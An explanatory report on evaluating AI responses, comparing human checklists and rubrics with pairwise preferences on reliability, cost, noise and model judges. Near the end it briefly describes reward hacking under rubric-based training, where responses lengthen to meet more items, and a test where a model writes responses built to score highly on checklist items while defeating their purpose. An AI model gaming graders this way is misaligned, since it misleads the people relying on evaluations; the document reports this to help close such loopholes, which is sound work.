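Medical schools have long tested doctors on simulated patients and procedures, with an examiner who either ticks off actions on a checklist or grades broader qualities on what they call a global rating scale. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies that used both, most of them on surgery and other procedures:

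| Measure | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Reliability across test stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either method, so yes-or-no items don't always produce more agreement. Global ratings were more consistent than checklist scores across stations, where candidates perform different tasks. They may capture a general skill that checklists for individual tasks miss, or they may reward an irrelevant trait that candidates show at every station, such as a confident manner. The two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.76 in the 16 studies that reported one, so they mostly ranked candidates similarly.

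Checklist scores and global ratings can rank the same people differently. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors interviewed actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that they skipped questions they didn't need, while the checklist gave credit for asking everything.

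Checklists, like pairwise preferences, can reward length. If a user describes a harmless symptom and a short, expert response correctly explains why it is harmless, a checklist that requires six possible causes will give a higher score to a longer, less useful response.

The comparison with doctors is limited because an experienced doctor can rule out a cause silently and still treat the patient correctly, while a user has only the words in the response. A warning the model omits can't help the user, even if the reasoning for omitting it was sound. Checklist writers therefore have a stronger case for requiring explicit safety advice from a model than for requiring a doctor to ask every question. Their case for requiring a model to list every possible cause is much weaker.

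## What each method costs in time and money

Comparing two responses usually takes less time than answering a checklist, and someone has to write the checklist first. But the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. Which method is cheaper therefore depends mainly on how many responses each prompt has, how many pairs annotators compare, and how long the checklist takes to write.

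### A formula for each method

For one prompt, the two methods take this many minutes:

**checklist time = w + k × n × a**

**preference time = k × m × c**

- *w* is the time it takes to write and check the checklist.
- *k* is the number of annotators who judge each response or pair.
- *n* is the number of responses to the prompt.
- *a* is the time one annotator takes to answer the checklist for one response.
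- *m* is the number of pairs that annotators compare.
- *c* is the time one annotator takes to compare one pair.

The cost in money is each person's time multiplied by their pay. The checklist's author may earn more than the annotators, so *w* may need its own rate. A fixed checklist is written only once for the whole study, so *w* is very small per prompt.

If annotators compare every pair, *m* is n(n − 1)/2. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a response with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two. Leaving out the writing, comparing every pair is cheaper when

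**(n − 1)/2 × 1.92 < 4.73**

which holds for up to five responses. Five responses take 19.2 minutes to compare and 23.7 to score. At six, comparing becomes slightly dearer, at 28.8 minutes against 28.4.

These totals are rough because they use medians, which don't reflect how long the slowest judgments take. Yang and colleagues recorded 242 hours for about 3,000 judgments, an average of 4.8 minutes across both methods, while the midpoint of the two medians is 3.3 minutes. A budget should use mean times from a pilot. The lawyers also saw only three responses per task. With six, each comparison might take less time because the annotator has already read all the responses, or more time because she has forgotten some of them.

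Raters' hourly pay can affect the cost more than the choice of method does. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of other lawyers at $125. At those rates, a comparison costs $32 with a large-firm lawyer and $4 with another lawyer, while a rubric score costs about $79 and $10, respectively.

### What writing adds

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for writing checklists. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing weighted checklists for judging AI-generated notes on 823 medical cases. They produced 3,108 accepted checklists, at an average of 17.7 minutes each, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. That time includes reading the case and several versions of the note. The study used only 1,646 of the checklists, with a median of five items, so each one it used cost about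 $56.

Longer checklists for specialised work cost more. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, paid three experts per task between $44.10 and $73.50 each. It reports a total of about $154,000 for 872 tasks, or $177 per task and $12.50 per checklist item, although the pay also covered a reference answer. In *ProfBench* (2025), experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 professional tasks, which included devising the prompt, writing 15 to 60 checklist items and marking three responses. Reviewers found that 41.4% of the items needed improvement at some stage, so a budget should allow for checking as well as drafting.

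Suppose that a legal checklist takes an hour to write and check, and that the other times are the lawyers' medians. With one annotator per judgment, each prompt takes this many minutes:

| Responses | Checklist, without writing | Checklist, with writing | Every pair | Each response against two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 74.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 28.4 | 88.4 | 28.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 56.8 | 116.8 | 126.7 | 23.0 |
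| 20 | 94.6 | 154.6 | 364.8 | 38.4 |

The checklist takes an hour to write. When that hour is counted, the checklist is cheaper than comparing every pair if there are at least twelve responses, rather than at least six. With three annotators per judgment, the threshold drops from twelve to nine, because they all use the same checklist and it is written only once.

If annotators compare each response with only two others, pairwise preferences take less time than checklists, however many responses there are. At these speeds, annotators could compare each response with up to four others in less time than they would need to answer a checklist, even one already written.

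Suppose a developer starts with three responses per prompt and adds one from a new model every month. Evaluating a new response with the checklist takes 4.73 minutes. Comparing that response with every earlier one takes 5.8 minutes in the first month and 26.9 in the twelfth. After a year, the total per prompt is 131 minutes for the checklist, including the time to write it, and 202 minutes for comparing every pair. If annotators compare each new response with just two earlier ones, the total is 52 minutes.

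Both methods need some upkeep as models improve. If a new model beats an old opponent almost every time, the comparison shows little about how good the new model is, so the developer has to keep choosing recent opponents. Checklists can become too easy. When the developers of the medical note-writing system updated its underlying models, the median score rose from about 83% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%. To tell the best notes apart, someone would have to write harder items and apply them to the older notes too.

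### Measured costs of answering and comparing

Qin and colleagues also compared the cost of three ways to answer the checklists for their 50 trial instructions and five models. Their 2024 figures leave out the cost of writing the questions:

| Who answered | Cost | Time | Items answered as the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | 100%, by definition |
| Three crowd workers per instruction | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% |
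| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% |

The table treats the experts' majority answer as correct, so it can't show how often the experts were wrong. It may also make the crowd workers look like better value than they are, because the 84% applies to single items, and the workers' verdicts on pairs of responses matched the experts' only about half the time.

Some of the saving came from low pay. Each worker received $1 for judging five responses to one instruction, before the platform's fee. If the 36 hours are working time, they earned about $4.17 an hour, while the researchers priced experts' time at $59 an hour. The $1 rate was the same for the harder instructions, which have more than twice as many checklist items on average. Workers were 90% accurate on the easier instructions and 81% accurate on the harder ones. Harder questions explain some of that drop, but a flat rate also gives workers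 a reason to hurry through long checklists.

Comparisons aren't always quicker than judging one thing at a time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed eight people judging how well captions described images. Rating a caption from 1 to 5 took 10.16 seconds on average, and choosing the better of two captions for the same image took 9.52. Only four of the eight people were faster at choosing, and the time saved was not significant.

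The likely reason is that a comparison requires reading two captions. A comparison saves time only if the easier decision makes up for the extra reading, which is hard when the whole task takes ten seconds. Minni and colleagues cite an earlier study of paintings, which people can take in at a glance, where a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. Long responses take much longer to read than captions, but annotators using a checklist may have to return to the text for every item. Neither study timed checklists, so researchers should time both methods on their own material.

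### Why a cheap judgment can be expensive

A study pays for judgments but wants a conclusion, such as which of two responses is better. The less reliable each judgment is, the more of them it takes to reach one. If annotators make independent mistakes, these numbers give a 95% chance that the majority is right:

| Chance that one judgment is right | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 65 |
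| 70% | about 15 |
| 80% | about 7 |

Suppose one method takes one minute per judgment and is right 60% of the time, while another takes two minutes and is right 70% of the time. Collecting enough judgments for a dependable answer takes 65 minutes with the first method and 30 with the second. However, extra judgments don't correct a mistake that annotators share.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) studied this trade-off between the noise in a judgment and the information it carries. Unlike a comparison, a score can show how far apart two items are as well as which ranks higher. Researchers can always turn scores into comparisons, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this guarantees scores are at least as useful only if people make the same kinds of error in both tasks.

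To test the assumption, the researchers ran seven experiments with 100 crowd workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two things had the larger number, then turned the numbers into comparisons:

| Task | Errors when scoring | Errors when comparing | Time scoring | Time comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality, clarity and relevance of taglines | 31% | 29% | 342 s | 251 s |
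| Areas of circles | 18% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 46% | 40% | 525 s | 144 s |
| Ages from photographs | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
| Distances between cities | 46% | 17% | 305 s | 84 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 31% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Relevance of search results | 27% | 22% | 185 s | 105 s |

For taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, the error figures measure how often workers disagreed. The times are medians for a whole set of questions. Workers who made comparisons saw the questions in pairs, so they probably gave fewer answers, which may explain part of the time saved.

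Comparing produced fewer errors on every task, but that doesn't settle which method gives the better final estimate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues proved that comparisons are better overall when the noise in each one is low enough relative to the noise in a score. Let *d* be the number of things judged and *N* the total number of judgments, spread evenly. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of the random error in a score, and σₚ the same for a comparison. The average squared error in the estimated qualities is then

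**from scores: σₛ² × d/N**

**from comparisons: between 0.0008κ × σₚ² × d/N and (5/κ²) × σₚ² × d/N**

Here κ is at most 1/4, and it shrinks when the responses differ so much that their comparisons become predictable. If all annotators agree that A beats B, their judgments show which is better, but not by how much. Since *d*/*N* appears in every expression, collecting more judgments doesn't change which method is better.

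The limits for comparisons are too far apart to locate the threshold exactly. Even with κ at its maximum, the formulas guarantee that comparisons are better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the noise in both methods with a small pilot on questions whose answers are known.

A small example shows how noise and speed work together. Suppose that Response A is better than Response B by one point on some scale, and that a single score has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 20 scores for each response, A gets the higher average about 94% of the time. Comparisons do better or worse than this depending on their own noise:

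| Noise in one comparison | One comparison is right | Majority of 40 is right | Majority of 80 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 points | 60% | 90% | 96% |

With 40 judgments each, comparing is better than scoring if its noise is 2 points and worse if its noise is 4 points. But if a comparison takes half as long as a score, annotators can make 80 comparisons in the time it takes to give 40 scores, and comparing is better at either noise level.

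The researchers found a similar pattern when they combined the judgments of five workers per method. Comparisons gave much better estimates of the distances between cities, where scores had been far noisier. For spelling mistakes, where the error rates were closer, the two methods estimated the amounts almost equally well, with a squared error of 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons, and comparisons put the paragraphs in a better order. None of the tasks used checklists. The reasoning carries over because a checklist total is a kind of score, but the total could be more or less noisy than a single number.

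Noise also affects which pairs to choose when annotators compare only some of them. For a fixed number of judgments, the mathematical limit on the error grows as the number of responses increases. It grows at the same rate whether annotators compare every pair or compare each response with a few others spread well across the set, but much faster if only one compared pair links two groups of responses. A developer who adds a model every month could easily create such groups by comparing new models mostly with one another, so each new batch should be compared with several older models.

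### Letting a model answer the checklist

The main economic argument for checklists is that people can write a checklist once and a language model can then answer it for every new response. In the formula, human time falls to *w* plus the time needed to check the model's answers. Huang and colleagues paid an average of $0.27 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro judge a research report on roughly 300 items, or about a tenth of a cent per item.

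Having a model apply checklists can save clinicians a lot of work. Shah, Hines and colleagues used a model to apply the clinicians' checklists, along with some model-written ones, to seven versions of the note-writing system, producing more than 216,000 scores. Even at one minute per score, clinicians would have needed 3,600 hours to do this themselves, nearly four times as long as they spent on the checklists.

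They accepted a checklist only if, in all three runs, the model using it scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. Just over half passed. This is a sensible check, but it tests each checklist on only two notes, which the clinician had already read. It doesn't show that the model and the clinician would answer each item the same way.

Models can also write the checklists, at about $0.02 each in this study. For the last three versions of the system, the rankings from model-written checklists agreed with those from clinicians' checklists about as well as the rankings from two clinicians' checklists agreed with each other. This was partly because the clinicians' checklists agreed less with each other once most notes were good. Two checklists can also produce similar rankings while checking different things, so this is weak evidence that model-written checklists can replace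 clinicians' checklists.

Recent studies that check single answers find moderate agreement between models and people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three low-priced language models and two classifiers built to choose among fixed answers. Depending on the judge, they matched 76% to 81% of teaching assistants' answers about students' chemistry work and 70% to 80% of physicians' majority answers on HealthBench. The HealthBench results are close to the rate at which two physicians agree, about 78%. But about 77% of HealthBench cases pass, so if this sample was similar, a judge that always answered "met" would have done about as well.

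Using several models as a panel may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors.

Clearer rubric wording can make model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026 with five model judges. They had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human judgments. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change (estimated difference −0.007,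 interval −0.037 to 0.021).

On HealthBench, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement, though it changed only 5 of the 34 items. A model that rewrites an ambiguous item has to choose one meaning, and without human judgments there is no way to check that people had the same meaning in mind. Developers could still use disagreement between models to find unclear items cheaply, then ask the checklist's author what each one means. All 129,770 model judgments in the experiment cost $236.69.

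Some model graders compare well with untrained people. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that GPT-4.1 cost over 1,000 times less than nonexpert staff, and over 400 times less than the same people would have cost at crowd-work rates. Its scores were slightly closer to the experts' than the nonexperts' scores were for school essays, and at least as close for biology answers. Only three nonexperts took part in each test. Having the model break the scoring guide into separate criteria never clearly helped, and it raised GPT-4.1's average error from 0.098 to 0.235 when judging whether models had complied with harmful requests. Because a model wrote those criteria, the result is weak evidence about checklists that people write.

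Models can also compare responses, so low running costs are not unique to checklists. On the lawyers' tasks, GPT-5.4's ranking of the quality levels had a low average correlation with the lawyers' ranking, at 0.375 for preferences and 0.200 for rubrics. A human-written checklist adds a written record of what people wanted, which they can use to check the model's answers.

The budget should include the time for that checking. Suppose a study has 100 prompts, 20 models and checklists that take an hour each to write. At the lawyers' speeds, people would need 258 hours to write the checklists and answer them for all 2,000 responses. If a language model answers the checklists and people check its answers for 200 responses, the total falls to 116 hours, including 100 for writing. Having people compare each response with four others would take 128 hours.

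Evaluating a twenty-first model would then take people 7.9 hours with the checklists, or 12.8 hours with pairwise comparisons against four other models. If a model judge answers the checklists, people would have almost nothing to do beyond checking a new sample. That check is still needed because the new model may make kinds of mistakes that the judge hasn't encountered before.

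## How to combine checklists with preferences

A study can use both checklists and preferences. Annotators can assess two responses in detail side by side, choose between them before seeing any checklist items, or use the items to guide their choice. Researchers can also use existing preferences to write or fix a checklist. The order of annotators' tasks affects what researchers can conclude, because earlier tasks can influence later ones.

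### Assessing two responses side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations by three methods. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking anything. The same three people judged each document by all three methods. The researchers paired systems of similar quality and converted the marked errors into scores, so every method produced a winner or a tie. Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts was:

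| Languages | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing without marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Marking two translations side by side produced the most agreement in both languages, but the gain was large only for German. Choosing between them without marking produced hardly more agreement than marking one translation at a time, so seeing both translations wasn't enough by itself to raise agreement much. Song and colleagues suggest that people who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and each person may do this differently.

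The study is only indirect evidence about yes-or-no checklist items, because the translators marked errors instead of answering set questions. They looked for errors anywhere in the text, highlighted each one, and gave it a category and a severity. A major error usually lowered the score by five points, and a minor one lowered it by one. With a checklist, the author decides in advance what to ask, and every item gets an answer. Error marking can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but it gives no credit for strengths, and an unmarked passage may be either correct or unread.

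Marking side by side also made the translators more consistent. If two translations share a faulty phrase, a translator should mark it in both. For translations shown together, the share of such errors marked in both rose from 26.8% to 67.5% for Chinese to English and from 45.1% to 78.7% for English to German. Consistency also rose between translations not shown together, by 20 and 18 percentage points respectively.

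Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 before marking pairs in 2024. Practice doesn't easily explain why consistency rose about twice as much for translations that appeared together. But a translator can copy a mistaken mark from one translation to the other, so greater consistency doesn't prove greater accuracy.

Song and colleagues estimate that choosing without marking costs about one-third less than marking one translation at a time. Choosing alone agreed with both marking methods on which system was better in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, both marking methods found one system significantly better, but the choices slightly favoured the other. Choosing alone is therefore a reasonable way to save money when a developer needs only a ranking and can accept missing some small differences.

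The benefit may be smaller for long responses. On the shortest third of the German segments, alpha for choosing without marking was 0.314. On the longest third, which averaged 129 words, it was 0.165, lower than the 0.231 for marking one at a time. Marking side by side kept its advantage on the longest German segments but not on the longest Chinese-to-English ones. These groups are small, but many language model responses are much longer than 129 words, so a pilot should use responses of realistic length.

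Annotators can also assess more than two outputs at once. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professionals marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. Showing three at once worked best overall. The average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

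Some of that saving may have come from less thorough work, since annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment when they saw three translations at once and 1.9 when they saw one. Every system also scored higher with three, by about four points on average. Scores from the two setups are therefore not comparable, and a study should show the same number of translations on every screen. Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation scored slightly lower beside a stronger one, so researchers should vary which systems appear together.

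To use this design with a checklist, the developer shows the annotator two responses in random positions, and the annotator answers each item for both before moving to the next. An annotator who notices that Customer 6 gets two sentences in hotel Response B will then check Response A for the same fault. This is most useful when the responses are similar and the developer needs to know exactly how they differ. The main risk is that annotators start judging which response is better instead of whether each one meets a fixed requirement.

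### Choosing first and answering items afterwards

If researchers want to know which response people prefer and why, annotators should choose between the responses before they see any checklist items, just as they should give an overall rating before answering a checklist.

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built this order into an interface for judging computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 raters made over 120,000 comparisons. A rater read a sentence, listened to two anonymous recordings of it, and chose one of them, "both good" or "both bad". The software then permanently locked that answer and displayed six questions comparing the recordings on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, background noise, and skipped words or unintended sounds.

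The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the overall choice from the six answers. On five languages held out of training, it was right 86.1% of the time. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions. Noise contributed little, probably because most of the systems produced clean audio. A noisy system could still lose badly, so this result doesn't justify removing the question about noise.

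The lock doesn't stop the choice from influencing the six answers, so they may not be the independent breakdown of the preference that Anand and colleagues describe. This halo effect would make the choice easier to predict from the answers. Researchers could check for it by predicting each rater's choice from the answers of other people who hadn't made an overall choice.

After annotators choose between two text responses, the same interface could show a yes-or-no checklist for each one. Cases where the choice and the checklist disagree would be the most informative. If most annotators choose hotel Response B although Response A meets more items, the checklist may lack an item about interesting detail, or the annotators may have missed the two rules that Response B breaks. Asking annotators to write a short reason for their choice before they see the checklist would help researchers tell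 these explanations apart.

Collecting both kinds of judgment costs more than collecting just one. When the budget is small, researchers can collect preferences for every pair and reveal the checklist for only a random sample of pairs.

### Using items to guide the choice

When the aim is to apply an agreed standard and annotators' personal tastes would get in the way, annotators can study the checklist first and use it to choose between responses. For example, a law firm may want every reviewer to put the correct statute ahead of elegant writing.

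For *LegalRewardBench*, legal annotators used a reference answer to write a rubric for each task. A language model scored most candidate responses against these rubrics, while fixed rules scored responses to a few tasks, such as predicting a prison sentence. The researchers selected pairs with a clear difference in score, and law students then chose the better response in each pair. The students were instructed to base their choice primarily on the rubric. If two responses were similar on the rubric, they could choose based on another clear fault, such as a serious professional error. They could also report bad items in a note.

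The researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs on which the student's choice matched the automatic scores. The checking took 560 hours, including time spent on discarded pairs, so it averaged about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

In *LegalRewardBench*'s double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed 79.2% of the time when ties counted and 83.9% when they didn't. This shows only that people can apply the rubrics fairly consistently, though the paper treats it as support for the method. Agreement was highest on writing tasks, at 96%, but annotators also saw the scoring model's reasons in the instructions for those tasks. Reading the same reasons may have led them to the same answer.

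These preferences aren't independent evidence that the rubrics are valid, because the rubrics helped determine which pairs the students saw, how they chose, and which choices the researchers kept. Suppose a checklist picks the response that people would prefer in 70 of 100 pairs. If researchers discard the other 30 pairs and test the checklist on the rest, it will appear to be right every time.

An independent test needs annotators who have never seen the checklist. They should judge a random sample of pairs, including some that the filter would have removed. Researchers should also report how many pairs they discarded and read some of those pairs, because the disagreements may reveal items missing from the checklist.

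Some outside evidence supports using *LegalRewardBench* for its intended purpose, testing models that judge legal responses. The researchers had ten judges pick the best of four responses to questions from two other legal benchmarks. Judges that did better on *LegalRewardBench* tended to pick better responses, with a rank correlation of 0.976. However, the test used only 50 questions from each benchmark, and the average results ranged only from 50.9 to 54.3.

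### Learning a checklist from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to write a checklist for judging them. Researchers can therefore collect preferences and train a model to write checklist items that explain those preferences.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a model a preferred and a rejected response and ask what distinguishes them. In one example, a user asks to make the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both are negative, so a checklist item that requires only a negative sentence would not separate them. The contrast suggests another item, that the response should keep the rest of the original meaning.

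Liu and colleagues then keep a rubric only if the same model, using that rubric, picks the preferred response. This removes some bad rubrics, but it's a weak test when there is only one pair. A useless rubric would pass about half the time if the model chose at random, and more often if the model could pick the better response without help. A stronger test is whether rubrics written this way work on new pairs. In such tests on eight benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1, compared with 61.7 for the best existing judge of similar size.

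Lv and colleagues trained a model to write weighted rubrics for research reports without seeing the reports. During training, a judge model used each new rubric to score two reports that experts had already compared. The rubric-writing model received a reward if the report the experts preferred scored higher and a penalty if it didn't. A smaller part of the reward came from a model's assessment of the rubric itself. The judge scored reports from 1 to 10 on each rubric item, rather than answering yes or no as with a checklist.

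The researchers divided the questions into ten parts. They used eight for training and one for checking progress, and kept the last for the final test. On that last part, the rubrics and other methods picked the experts' choice this often:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General rubrics written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 on request | 60.8% |
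| Rubrics learned from preferences | 65.7% |

The final test had roughly 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The learned rubrics clearly beat the general ones, but their lead over GPT-5's rubrics is less certain. None of the figures is very high, although two of the experts agreed with each other only 71.4% of the time.

### Why the test needs new preferences

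Held-out preferences are the ones researchers set aside for the final test. Without them, a checklist can look good by luck. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 useless items, each with a 50% chance of agreeing with any given preference. If researchers check every item against 100 preferences, about 28 items will agree with at least 60 of them. Those 28 items would agree with only about half of any new preferences.

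Researchers should split the training and test data by prompt, as Lv and colleagues did. If pairs from one prompt appear in both sets, a model can learn something that applies only to that prompt, such as the name of the correct statute. Researchers should also finish choosing the items and weights before they look at the test results. If they keep revising the checklist to improve those results, the test preferences are no longer held out.

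### Repairing a checklist with preferences

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) use preferences to choose among items that apply to many prompts. They took 1,000 pairs from each of four collections and had a model list the qualities on which the two responses differed. They merged similar qualities and selected 20, partly by how often each one appeared. But a quality on which responses often differ may not predict which one people prefer. Responses often differ in length, for example, yet people may prefer the longer one only about half the time.

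Roy and colleagues therefore added a selection step, which kept an item only if the preferred response scored higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applied. They then tested the lists on 3,000 other pairs from each collection. Selection raised the average accuracy of three model judges from 65.0% to 68.6%, level with the best of five existing methods, whose accuracies ranged from 67.5% to 68.7%.

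The selected list was worse in ways that accuracy does not measure. On one collection, the average share of its items that applied to a given prompt fell from 58% to 34%. Across all four, the items did slightly worse on a check of whether they were clear and covered only one thing, and the judges agreed with each other slightly less. One of the collections, UltraFeedback, also contains preferences from AI systems, so part of the gain may reflect AI preferences.

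The researchers also tried to close loopholes in the checklist items. One model wrote responses designed to score highly on an item while defeating its purpose, and another model checked which attempts succeeded. Having a model rewrite the items, for example to state what should not earn credit, reduced the success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Accuracy on the held-out preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the loopholes or the improvement. The success rates are approximate, because people who reviewed responses flagged by the checking model agreed with it in only 72.7% of cases.

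### Copying length bias into the items

Testing on held-out preferences protects against checklist items that match the training pairs by chance, but not against items that reflect a bias in all the data. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 60% of pairs for no good reason. An item that rewards length will match their choices in about 60% of both the training and test pairs, so it will look valid. It may also be hard to recognise as a length item, because it is likely to be worded as something like "Does the response explain each point in depth?"

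Splitting the test results by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response can expose an item that only tracks length. Such an item would agree with people whenever they preferred the longer response and disagree whenever they preferred the shorter one. The test set needs enough pairs in which people preferred the shorter response. RubricBench is useful here because it includes many pairs in which the worse response is much longer.

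Even checklists that weren't learned from preferences can reward length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to medical cases. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers rose from about 500 characters to 1,900, and both models' rubric scores rose with length. The longer answers may have contained more useful medical information, so the higher scores aren't necessarily a sign of bias.

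Whether longer responses score higher on a checklist seems to depend on the type of item. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters while it trained on rubric scores. Longer responses met more of the items that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting items that require something to be absent. This correlation doesn't establish that the rubric caused the growth. Still, a checklist learned from preferences should include some items that a response can fail by adding text, such as "Is the response free of claims that the source doesn't support?"

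Removing all influence of length would also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers reduced the influence of length on a trained judge. The judge then matched people's preferences less often overall, and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people favoured the longer response. A better approach is to have someone read the learned checklist items, delete those that reward length for its own sake, and name the missing content that made the shorter responses worse.

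### Using a checklist only for difficult pairs

Checklists may be unnecessary when the better response is already clear. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* with eight model judges, the largest of which was GPT-4o. Each judge first compared each pair of responses ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If its verdicts conflicted often enough, the judge compared the pair again using a checklist that GPT-4o had written. Otherwise, the original majority verdict stood.

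The researchers tested six ways of writing the checklists with each of the eight judges, for 48 combinations. When judges chose between two responses, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 combinations, and it often beat both using no checklists and using one for every pair. When judges scored a single response from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination.

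That contrast may come more from the data than from the formats. The comparison task had 885 pairs, and people agreed on their labels over 90% of the time. The scoring task had only 250 responses, and the experts who had rated them for Qin and colleagues agreed much less. An improvement is harder to detect in a small sample with inconsistent ratings.

The study also casts some doubt on using human ratings as the standard. The researchers looked for checklist items whose removal brought a judge's scores closer to people's. They read a sample of these items and considered more than 85% usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with items that people had written. Perhaps the raters had overlooked reasonable requirements. But the judge in this part of the study was a small model, which may have answered good items badly.

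The results suggest a cheaper procedure for human annotation that researchers could test. Two or three people would state a preference for each pair, and new annotators would then use a checklist to judge only the pairs on which the first group disagreed. The saving would depend on how often people disagree. The three experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues disagreed on 42% of pairs, so the other 58% would have needed no checklist.

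Furuhashi and colleagues did not have people use checklists selectively, so their study doesn't show that this would work. A model's judgments may be inconsistent because of uncertainty, which a list of requirements could help resolve. But two people may disagree because they want different things, and a checklist would hide that difference by making both judge according to its author's preferences.

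Annotators can agree on the wrong response. If all three prefer the longer of two legal memos and miss its invented citation, no one would apply the checklist to that pair. Researchers who try this procedure should therefore also have annotators apply the checklist to a random sample of the unanimous pairs, and record how often they find a serious fault in the preferred response.
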